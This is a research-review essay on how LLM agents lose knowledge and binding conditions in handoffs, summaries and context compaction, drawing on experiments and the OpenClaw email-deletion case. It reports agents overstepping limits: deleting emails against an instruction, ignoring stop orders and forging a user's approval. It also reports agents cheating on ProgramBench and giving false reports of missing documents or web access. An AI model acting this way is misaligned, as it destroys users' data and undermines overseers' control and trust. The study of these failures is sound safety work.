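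No published experiment appears to compare a council with a single check, or with holding back, on actions an agent can't undo. The case for using councils before such actions therefore rests on the calculation and on a value of d that nobody has measured. Researchers could use the tasks of Liu and colleagues, collect the wrong actions a single agent was about to take, and count how many a council stops. They would also have to count how many right actions the council blocks, and give the rival checks the same record as the council.

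## How much of what an agent has learned survives a written summary?

A council deciding whether to delete the customer table usually works from a summary, as does any agent that takes over the job. Suppose one program reads the table at the end of each quarter, and the council approves the deletion without taking that program into account. The first agent may never have learned about the program, because it saw one odd entry in the logs and didn't know what it meant. It may have known about the program but left it out of the summary. Or it may have mentioned the program, and the council members overlooked it.

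Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A required field in the brief can remind a writer to include what it knows, and clearer wording can help a reader notice it. Neither helps if the writer never worked out that the program exists, in which case it needs more evidence.

### Early counts of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to sort such failures. They studied transcripts from seven multi-agent systems, most of them running on GPT-4o or Claude 3 models, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. Loss of earlier conversation history made up only about 3 per cent of the failures they recorded.

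Several of the same researchers later applied the list to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses computer outages, in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026). Models differed widely in how often they lost earlier history. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 24 per cent of its runs, Kimi K2 in 7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In long runs, GPT-OSS-120B could forget the alerts it was supposed to investigate. These are percentages of runs, while the earlier 3 per cent is a percentage of failures, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend over time.

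Newer models still lose information when each agent has its own private files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the lead agent's final report listed documents as "not provided" although another agent had them and the lead agent had never asked for them. Someone who reads only the report can't tell whether the lead agent made a mistake or lied.

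A transcript can show that an agent read a fact and didn't pass it on, but it is much less useful for showing whether an agent had worked out a rule that nobody had stated. To measure that, a researcher has to know in advance what the agent could have learned.

### A chain of agents in a world with hidden rules

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games, or "worlds", for this purpose. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate the right dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the game ends. The screen explains none of this, so the agent has to work out which of its moves made the lamps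 change or ended the game.

The agent's score for an attempt is the number of marks it reaches, from 0 to 5. Every attempt uses a new layout with the same rules, so a successor needs to know the rules and gains nothing from copying its predecessor's moves. The designer of each world stated its rules in a note of at most 300 characters, about 50 words. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of attempts with this note and 0.6 per cent without it.

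The designer's note shows that 300 characters are enough and that the models can act on a good note, so poor reading can't explain most of what a chain of agents loses in these worlds. Poor reading can still cause problems, since several of the designer's notes contained every rule but didn't work until Liu reworded them.

Liu compared two ways of making eight attempts. In one, a single agent made them all and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents made one attempt each. Each agent received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor and, after playing, wrote a new note for its successor. The table gives average scores, which for the single agent and the chain cover attempts five to eight.

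| Model | No information | Chain of eight | One agent | Designer's note | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

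The last column is the part of the single agent's learning that didn't pass through the notes. If M is the single agent's score, R the chain's and S the score with no information, the share lost is

(M − R) / (M − S)

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the loss is (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26 per cent, and across the six models it ranges from 19 to 48 per cent. With four of them, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt. With the other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the chain did only as well as the single agent had after two and a half to three attempts. The chains learned more slowly than the single agents but were still improving at the end.

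### Summaries of summaries

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, it gets a short note instead of the full history, and each note after the first is based on an earlier note. Liu separated the effects of these differences with two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of the earlier attempts and no note. In the other, each agent played from a 300-character note whose writer could read the complete record. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten worlds where it lost most.

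| Arrangement | What the writer of a note reads | What the next player reads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | The previous note and one attempt | A 300-character note | 1.65 |
| Writer has the record | The record of every attempt | A 300-character note | 3.47 |
| No notes | – | The record of every attempt | 4.29 |
| One agent | – | Its own history | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks, which splits into

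(4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent accounts for −0.05 marks of the loss, so it did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each summary from the previous summary lowered it by another 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 per cent of its loss when the writer could read the record. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 per cent, and compressing once lowered its score about as much as compressing repeatedly. Liu suggests that Terra is also worse at summarising a full record.

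The figures of 70 and 82 per cent probably overstate the effect, because Liu picked the ten worlds in which each model's chain had fallen furthest behind. Some of those chains must have had bad luck, so a second chain of any kind would tend to do better on the same worlds. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Liu avoided this problem by also giving the writer the full record on all 56 worlds. The chain's score rose from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the gain excludes zero but is wide, running from 0.15 to 0.64 marks.

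Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The next agent has no more to read, but the writer has to read a record that grows with every attempt, so the two chains didn't have equal budgets. If the record doesn't fit into the writer's context, the writer has to read it in parts or search it.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives separate evidence against repeated summarising. Many agents keep a memory of lessons from earlier tasks and rewrite it after each new task. In an experiment with a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or merge their records of past episodes mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to merge theirs.

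### What the notes left out

Liu also had a separate model judge whether the notes stated each fact about a world correctly, stated it wrongly or left it out. Each world has five to eight of these facts, such as what the goal is or what ends an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 30 per cent of the facts after the first attempt and 50 per cent by the fifth, with no improvement after that. On 12 worlds that included the hardest, its later notes contained 24 per cent of the facts in the ordinary chain and 47 per cent when the writer could read the full record.

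Liu's explanation is that an agent can discover some rules only by comparing several attempts. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may leave it out of its summary, not knowing that it matters. When the next agent sees the lamp blink in a different situation, it can't compare the two. The same could happen with the customer table. If one agent sees a program read the table on 31 March and its successor sees another read on 30 June, each may dismiss the entry it sees, although the two together would look like a quarterly pattern in the full log.

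The scores fit this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost 0.03 marks on worlds that the single agent solved within two attempts, 0.62 on those it solved on its third or fourth attempt, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. The two strongest models lost most on worlds with machines like the one above. The four weaker models lost less on those worlds, because even a single agent learned little about the machines, so a chain had little to pass on. They lost more on worlds that the strongest models found easy. A better model may therefore hand over today's tasks well but lose just as much on the harder tasks that people go on to give it.

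Forgetting also played a part. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89 per cent of cases. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14 per cent. If these rates applied equally to all facts, the share of correct facts would settle where gains and losses balance:

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 0.56

This is close to the 50 per cent at which the notes stopped improving. The chain would end up with more facts if agents discovered them faster or dropped fewer. Each dropped fact was in the note the writer had received, so the writer can't have omitted it for lack of evidence. Some of these drops may be grading errors, since two models that graded the same notes agreed on only 91 per cent of the judgements.

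### Better instructions or a longer note

Liu tested three ways of asking for a better summary with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds, and only one raised the score. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note rather than write a new one scored 1.98, against 1.65 for the ordinary chain. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open scored 1.57. With 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95, against 2.48 for a plain request for a summary of the same length. Asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain scored 3.49 with 1,500 characters, against 3.83 for the plain request.

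Liu chose these worlds because the ordinary chain scored low in them, so any alternative had a good chance of looking better. That makes the failure of the instructions more convincing, but it doesn't show that such instructions are useless when the writer already knows what matters.

More space did help the plain request, whose score rose from 1.65 with 300 characters to 3.83 with 1,500, but 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Liu's explanation is that a longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet interpret, which a later agent can compare with its own. When the writer could read the full record, the score was 3.47 at both 300 and 1,500 characters.

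These results come from small artificial worlds, because Liu had to know what a perfect note would contain. Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to software or other real work. Real briefs can be much longer than 300 characters, but a real job also has far more to report than five to eight facts. The six models came from only two providers, and Liu hasn't published the code, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

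The experiment doesn't show that people would hand over their knowledge better either. It follows a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people learned video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. But each person had two attempts, and in many of Liu's worlds it takes more than one attempt to discover a rule. Liu's agents also faced a new layout each time, so they couldn't pass on a route.

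### Facts that the writer had

Facts that an agent knew but failed to pass on are easier to see in delegated programming work. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build an agent for a business, such as one that checks documents for violations of company policy. A lead agent questions a simulated business user and then directs a coding sub-agent. Each call to the sub-agent starts a new conversation, in which it sees only the instructions in that call and any files already in the workspace.

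Most of what gets lost this way is hard to measure, so the researchers focused on exact names that the finished program needs. For example, documents arrive in a field called "file_data", and a program that never looks for this field can't open them. The lead agent's instructions contain the name, but in one build Claude Opus 4.8 told its sub-agent only that the text was in "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent wrote a program that looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

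The researchers searched 292 builds by seven models for failures of this kind and for programs that returned their answers in the wrong fields. They then traced each failure to its source:

| Where the detail was lost | Builds |
|---|---|
| The lead agent never obtained it | 19 |
| The lead agent had it, but no instruction to the sub-agent contained it | 29 |
| The sub-agent received it and still made the error | 6 |

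They call the 29 cases hand-off losses. All of them concern documents, which only three of the seven tasks used, so the rate was 9.9 per cent across all builds but 23 per cent across the 126 builds for those three tasks.

Even this is a lower bound. If the lead agent passed on the name only after the sub-agent had written the code, the researchers counted the failure as the sub-agent's error. The search also covers only exact field names, so it would miss a business rule or an answer from the user that the lead agent left out.

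Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in the 42 builds of the policy-checking task. Its specification had no separate section on input format, while a similar task with few losses included an explicit instruction to decode "file_data". Policy-checking builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The missing field can't explain this whole difference, because weaker models lost the field more often and would probably have scored lower anyway. Claude Opus 4.8's build that lacked the field scored 0.37, while another of its builds, whose instructions mentioned the file data, scored 0.50.

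In 18 builds each with documents, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B in eight. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their companies' own programming tools, where the agent writing the code could read the specification itself, none of the 54 builds failed this way. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file so that it no longer depends on the lead agent's wording, but this can't help in the 19 cases where the lead agent never asked the user for the detail.

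### Facts that the reader did not use

Only six of the failures in those builds happened after the sub-agent had received the right name, but a field name is easy to use once an agent has it. Agents can do worse with a message that contradicts what they already believe. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer with 500 that ended with a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35 per cent. But the agents failed to recover from a mistake, for example by ignoring a correction, in 94 per cent of the failed debates and 37 per cent of the successful ones. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered.

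When the agents debated two sets of questions that require linking several facts, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. The tool let agents look up facts instead of relying on what the others had written. Increasing the group from three agents to seven brought no significant improvement on the same questions.

However, agents might not use such access to check a message. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one case, an agent reported that it couldn't reach the web, although it could have done so through the command line, and the other agents accepted this and stopped trying. In Liu's chain, when GPT-6.1 Sol misstated a rule in a note, the next note repeated the error in 60 per cent of cases and corrected it in 16 per cent. A council that can open the logs may still rely on the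 brief's claim that no program uses the table and approve the deletion, unless the council's procedure requires a member to search the logs.

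## How does a condition that must be met become a mere suggestion?

An agent may fail to wait for a condition the council set, even when the message it receives has all the facts. Suppose the council decides that the deletion of the customer table must wait for the data owner. The chair could write, "Do not delete the table until the data owner approves." It could also write, "The data owner's approval is still outstanding, but no program seems to use the table." Both messages mention the missing approval, but only the first makes clear that the next agent has to wait. After reading the second, the agent may delete the table now and expect the approval to follow.

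Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, which means the next agent can still find the information in the brief, from operational preservation, which means the information still restricts what that agent may do. In their example of a vendor summary that lacks a security review, the brief called the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

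### The four parts of a binding condition

Sun and colleagues describe a binding condition as four pieces of information, written z = (s, q, o, f). For the customer table, they are:

- s, the stop status: the agent must not delete the table for now
- q, the prerequisite, or what is missing: an approval of this deletion
- o, the authority, or who can settle the matter: the data owner
- f, the fallback, or what the agent may do in the meantime: keep the table and write to the owner

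A brief that lacks one of these parts leaves the next agent to guess. Without the stop status, the agent may read the missing approval as background information. If the brief doesn't name the authority, the agent may accept an approval from someone who can't give it, or decide the matter itself. Without a fallback, the agent may see deleting the table as the only way to make progress. All four parts can fit in one sentence, so a short brief can still keep the condition.

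### Five ways to weaken it

The experiments covered six kinds of office task, including exports of customer data, exceptions to policy and changes to audit logs. In each one, the case passed from a reviewer to an executor through a written handoff, and the reviewer always identified the unmet condition correctly. The model that wrote the handoff did so in a setting designed to produce one of five kinds of weakening:

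- **Compression** shortens the brief. In one case, the writer left out that the approval for one ticket did not carry over to a copy of it, so the copy seemed to have approval too.
- **Plan assimilation** puts a plan or a deadline before the condition, which then looks like a detail of the plan. One brief treated removing sensitive passages from the vendor summary as enough preparation for sending it.
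- **Convergence** repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low. In one case, an exception that had expired and covered a different situation became a precedent, and the executor was to ask for help only if it still had doubts.
- **Ownership deferral** passes the open question to the next agent. One brief presented a note from memory as if it were an authorisation, and left the executor to deal with the approval without naming anyone who could grant it.
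- **Precedent substitution** uses an earlier approval in place of a current one. A brief about the customer table might mention that the owner approved the deletion of a similar table last month.

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The table shows the share of briefs with a weakened condition and the share of episodes in which the executor chose the forbidden action.

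| What happened to the condition | Weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence, with repeated low-risk claims | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Compression over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that kept the fields of the brief | 27.8% | 0% |

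Repeated compression damaged more briefs than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One possible reason is that nearly half of the compressed briefs still contained the fallback, so the executor had something safe to do. Another is that an agent given responsibility for the approval may treat the decision as its own. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

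"Weakened" covers both briefs that turn a requirement into a caveat and briefs that only omit a part the executor needs. To check the measure, Sun and colleagues had five other models rate 240 briefs without information about how each brief was produced or what the executor did. A majority of the models rated the condition as weakened in 1.6 per cent of the briefs that should have preserved it and 90.4 per cent of the others. Their ratings agreed less well with the original scoring on whether a brief named the right authority, so those figures are less certain.

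The rates don't measure how often ordinary briefs go wrong, because most of the settings pushed the writer towards a mistake. But a smaller test of compression suggests that little pressure is needed to cause one. A light summary weakened the condition in 25 per cent of cases and never led to a forbidden action. After a normal summary with two simulated handoffs, all 48 briefs weakened the condition, and the executor chose the forbidden action 54.2 per cent of the time. With three or four handoffs and a claim that everyone had agreed to deliver, that share rose to about 80 per cent. The number of handoffs and the wording changed together, so either may have caused the increase.

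Models also differed widely. Across all settings, including those that passed the condition on in full, GPT-5.4 mini weakened 22.7 per cent of conditions and never took a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened 70.4 per cent and took the forbidden action in 43.1 per cent of episodes. When it reasoned before answering, it weakened slightly fewer conditions (64.8 per cent) but took the forbidden action more often (58.3 per cent of episodes). Developers therefore can't rely on extra reasoning to protect a condition.

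### Putting the force back

If the brief is the problem, repairing it should change what the executor does. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding single parts of the condition to weak briefs, running 64 episodes for each kind of repair.

| Part added to the brief | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| What is missing | 73.4% |
| Who can settle it | 21.9% |
| What the agent may do meanwhile | 10.9% |
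| Stop status | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Telling the executor what was missing made little difference. It could read that an approval was missing and still go ahead, as happened with the vendor summary. Adding the stop status ended all the forbidden actions.

These repairs used newly written briefs each time, so some of the differences could come from the wording. In a stricter test, the researchers ran each of 64 fixed briefs through two versions of the executor, for 128 runs per repair. Without a repair, the executor recognised the condition as binding in 6.2 per cent of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. With all four parts restored, it recognised the condition in 99.2 per cent and never chose the forbidden action. When the repair left out only the stop status, the executor recognised the condition in 40.6 per cent of runs and chose the forbidden action in 7.0 per cent.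 When the repair left out any one of the other parts instead, it never chose the forbidden action.

Besides adding sentences, the repair corrected the brief's status fields and replaced the recommended action with the fallback. The executor's instructions also helped, because they told it to treat the brief as authoritative, to stop for an explicit block, and to proceed despite caveats. An executor that follows these instructions will almost inevitably obey a stop label and ignore a mild warning. A more sceptical agent might question a weak brief, so the 85.2 per cent may be too high for real systems. The tasks were also all synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The finding more likely to carry over is that an executor that trusts its brief needs a clear order to stop, not just a mention of the problem.

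### A safe action after a bad handoff

A developer can also change the executor's instructions instead of the brief. Sun and colleagues told the executor to check whether the information it could see authorised the action. With the same 64 damaged briefs, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. A stricter instruction, a simulated look-up of permissions, and an instruction to request human approval each brought the rate to zero. In these tests the executor could see the possible fallbacks, which may have made it easier to choose one.

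The check worked, but 95.3 per cent of the briefs still had a weakened condition. If the company only counts forbidden actions, it will conclude that the handoff is fine. Another agent that hasn't been told to check authorisation may later read the same brief from a shared memory and delete the table. Sun and colleagues didn't test such reuse, but the high rate of forbidden actions without a check makes the danger plausible. To find out whether handoffs work, a developer has to examine the briefs as well as the actions.

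The check is still just as useful, because it protects the data even when the brief is bad. Repairing the brief also means that every later reader receives the condition, including readers whose work the check doesn't cover.

### Rules that disappear when an agent summarises its own work

An agent can also lose a condition when it compacts its own record into a summary. Salle and colleagues examined this in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch, given its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent knows these rules only if its summary includes them.

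The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, even though the instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule can't be recovered, much like the learned facts that dropped out of chains of notes. Part of the increase may come from a change in the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the GPT models and lost fewer rules, so the averages for late compactions come mostly from models that lose more.

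The models differed widely in how many of the three rules their summaries omitted. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, and 80 per cent of its summaries contained none of the rules.

A developer would hardly notice the loss of rules from the scores. Salle and colleagues had agents compact their context after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and two other long tests. Compacting earlier, and so more often, made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later ones. But its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level, although its summaries had lost nearly all the rules.

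Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent can reread its code and test results from files after a compaction, but the rules exist only in the conversation. They suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without the rules, though not correctly. They therefore call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly".

The agents sometimes cheated, but losing the rules can't have started it, because the cheating began before the first compaction. The cheating may even have caused some of the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down. The experiment shows that rules disappear, but it doesn't show how much harm this causes.

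Real programming sessions show a similar pattern, though with smaller losses. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions. The resulting summaries kept 81 per cent of them. They dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, 35.9 per cent of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8 per cent of the limits on what the agent may touch. Instructions and limits were about six times as likely to disappear as requirements about what to build. "Do not delete the table without approval" is one such limit, and the agent could not recover it from the remaining files.

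### An agent that was told to wait

A widely reported case in February 2026 may have begun with the loss of such a condition. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of messages and ignored her orders to stop until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

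Yue blamed compaction. She explains in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, which, in her words, "lost my original instruction". The small inbox was a poor test because it never filled the agent's context.

The press accounts are based on Yue's posts and screenshots, so this is her explanation, not an established cause. She had also tried to remove all instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wasn't sure she had found them all. When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is weak evidence that the rule had survived,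 because her question repeated the rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. They gave it the same kind of request and 460 emails, too many to fit under the 100,000-token compaction limit. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The researchers continued from each of 20 summaries with five different phrases, which gave 100 sessions.

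No agent deleted anything before the compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. They did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary still contained it. These numbers fit Yue's explanation, though they come from just 20 separate summaries and one model.

Repeating the rule in the first message after the compaction reduced the deletions to 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote something that looked like the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The email deletion tool did not enforce the rule, so the rule protected the inbox only as long as the agent followed it.

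### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly. They call a rule such as "show me the draft before sending anything" a side constraint, because removing it changes which actions are acceptable but not the task itself. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 50 long records for each of three settings: chat, work with tools, and research. Most records had about 100,000 tokens. Eight methods of shortening the records kept an average of only 17 per cent of the constraints.

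That average includes two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns of the conversation, the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost almost every constraint. Without them the average is about 23 per cent. The results also varied widely. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98 per cent of the constraints in the research setting but 6.7 per cent in chat. The chat records consisted of well over a hundred separate conversations joined together, so a rule from the first one may have looked irrelevant by the end.

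Another test used 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. Salle and colleagues found a much higher rate, 81 per cent, in real sessions, but they counted requirements about what to build, which survive best, while Wang and colleagues looked for additional restrictions. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly open models, some of them small. The chance that a particular rule survives therefore depends heavily on the rule, the model and the record, and neither figure is a general rate.

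Users can make their constraints more likely to survive compaction. In the tool setting, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 per cent of constraints from the first message, 57 per cent of those from the middle and 80 per cent of those from the last message before the compaction. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat. In chat, an explicit instruction to preserve all of the user's constraints raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for a Qwen model, but most constraints were still lost.

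Storing the constraints separately worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and looks for instructions that should keep applying. The software adds them to a list that compaction doesn't touch, and places the list right after the new summary each time it compacts. The list contained between 90.3 and 95.1 per cent of the constraints, depending on the setting.

To test whether agents then obeyed the constraints, the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that met a constraint and one that broke it. It chose correctly about 54 per cent of the time with an ordinary summary, little better than guessing, and 93.4 to 96.3 per cent of the time with the list. In a smaller test, the model wrote its own reply or called a tool instead of choosing between options. It complied in 31.8 per cent of clear cases with the summary alone and in 99.7 per cent when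 the constraint came after the summary.

Only part of this gain comes from keeping the constraint. When the model received the entire conversation, including the constraint, it chose correctly only 59 to 71 per cent of the time. The list did better than the full conversation, probably because it put the constraint right before the question instead of 100,000 tokens earlier. An agent can overlook a rule in its context, so software should repeat the rule shortly before the agent acts.

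OpenClaw has a simpler form of separate storage, the file MEMORY.md. After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into this file, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A user who writes a rule there before the work starts doesn't depend on a model to recognise that it should last.

A list taken only from the user's messages would miss the condition on deleting the customer table, because the approval rule comes from company policy and a reviewer discovered that the approval was missing. The software would have to record such findings too, with all four parts of the condition, and remove the entry once the owner has approved. It should refuse the delete command until then, since agents in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails even after a reminder.

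## Should the next agent get the full record, a summary or a structured brief?

The reviewer can pass on its finding about the missing approval in its full record, a summary or a structured brief. If the next agent gets no text, it can still see from the database that the table exists, but not why nobody has deleted it.

### Taking over an interrupted repair

KC and Budathoki compared these options in programming work. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, began 75 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, each of which would take a person 15 minutes to four hours. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after the next test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted jobs. A successor then continued each job from the same files, with or without a text about the earlier work. The researchers told the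 successor to treat any such text as notes to verify, not as fact.

The successor was either Qwen again, Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2 24B. The table shows the share of jobs that ended with a correct repair and the median number of events. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
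| Files and full record | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Files and summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured brief | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Giving successors information about the earlier work reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59 per cent and the tokens read by 42 to 63 per cent. Without it, successors inspected the same files and reran the same tests. The full record was about nine times as long as either kind of brief at the start, but it still saved tokens overall because the successor needed far fewer steps. These figures exclude the work of writing the briefs, which requires a model to read the record first.

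The number of correct repairs rose less. The full record produced a statistically significant gain for all three successors, but the summary and the structured brief did so only for Devstral. The structured brief didn't clearly beat the summary. Their results differed by one job out of 181 with Qwen, one with Gemma and two with Devstral.

Part of Devstral's improvement came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 jobs, Qwen had already repaired the program when the researchers interrupted it. Devstral kept the repair intact in 47 of these when it saw only the files, and in 60 when it also had a summary. Those 13 additional jobs account for most of the 17 that the summary added overall. On the 110 jobs that still needed work, Devstral completed 15 with the files alone, 18 with a summary, 23 with a structured brief and 27 with the full record. A brief should therefore state what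 is finished or deliberately unchanged. Otherwise, an agent that finds the customer table and a prepared delete command may assume it only has to run the command.

No form was best for every repair. In one, only the agent given the full record succeeded, after 43 events. In another, only the agent given the structured brief succeeded, because the brief named the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the first agent's partial fix. In a third, the structured brief left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent given it failed, while the agents given the summary and the full record succeeded.

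All three models are fairly small. The researchers ran most jobs only once with each form, but when they repeated 40 of them three times with Qwen, the savings in events were about the same.

### When a strong agent does better without the record

The full record was the most useful form in that experiment, but it can hurt a strong model that takes over from a weak one. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switched models partway through each of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model always kept the first one's changes to the files. It also received the full record, a summary by either model, or only a note that another agent had started the work.

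If W is the weak model's success rate when it works alone, S the strong model's and R the rate after a handoff, the share of the gap that the pair recovers is

(R − W) / (S − W)

Luna alone solved 58.7 per cent of the tasks and Sol alone solved 83.7 per cent. When Sol took over from Luna without Luna's record, the pair solved 79.7 per cent, which closed 84 per cent of the gap between their solo scores. The table gives averages over seven switching points.

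| What the second model read | Opus after Haiku | Sol after Luna | Haiku after Opus | Luna after Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No record | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Opus solved 3.1 percentage points more tasks without the weak model's record than with it, and Sol solved 12.2 points more. Haiku and Luna did worse without the strong model's record, solving 4.7 and 5.6 points fewer. All four differences are larger than chance would explain. The weak models also had to redo work. Without the record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as with Sol's.

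Even without the record, the strong models did worse than if they had started from scratch, perhaps because the weak models' changes to the files also hindered them. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90 per task and solved 79.2 per cent of tasks, while continuing from the full record cost $1.61 and solved 69.2 per cent. With the GPT models, restarting would have cost more than continuing from the full record, $0.51 against $0.36, but would have solved 83.7 per cent of tasks instead of 67.5 per cent.

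### Why more context can mislead

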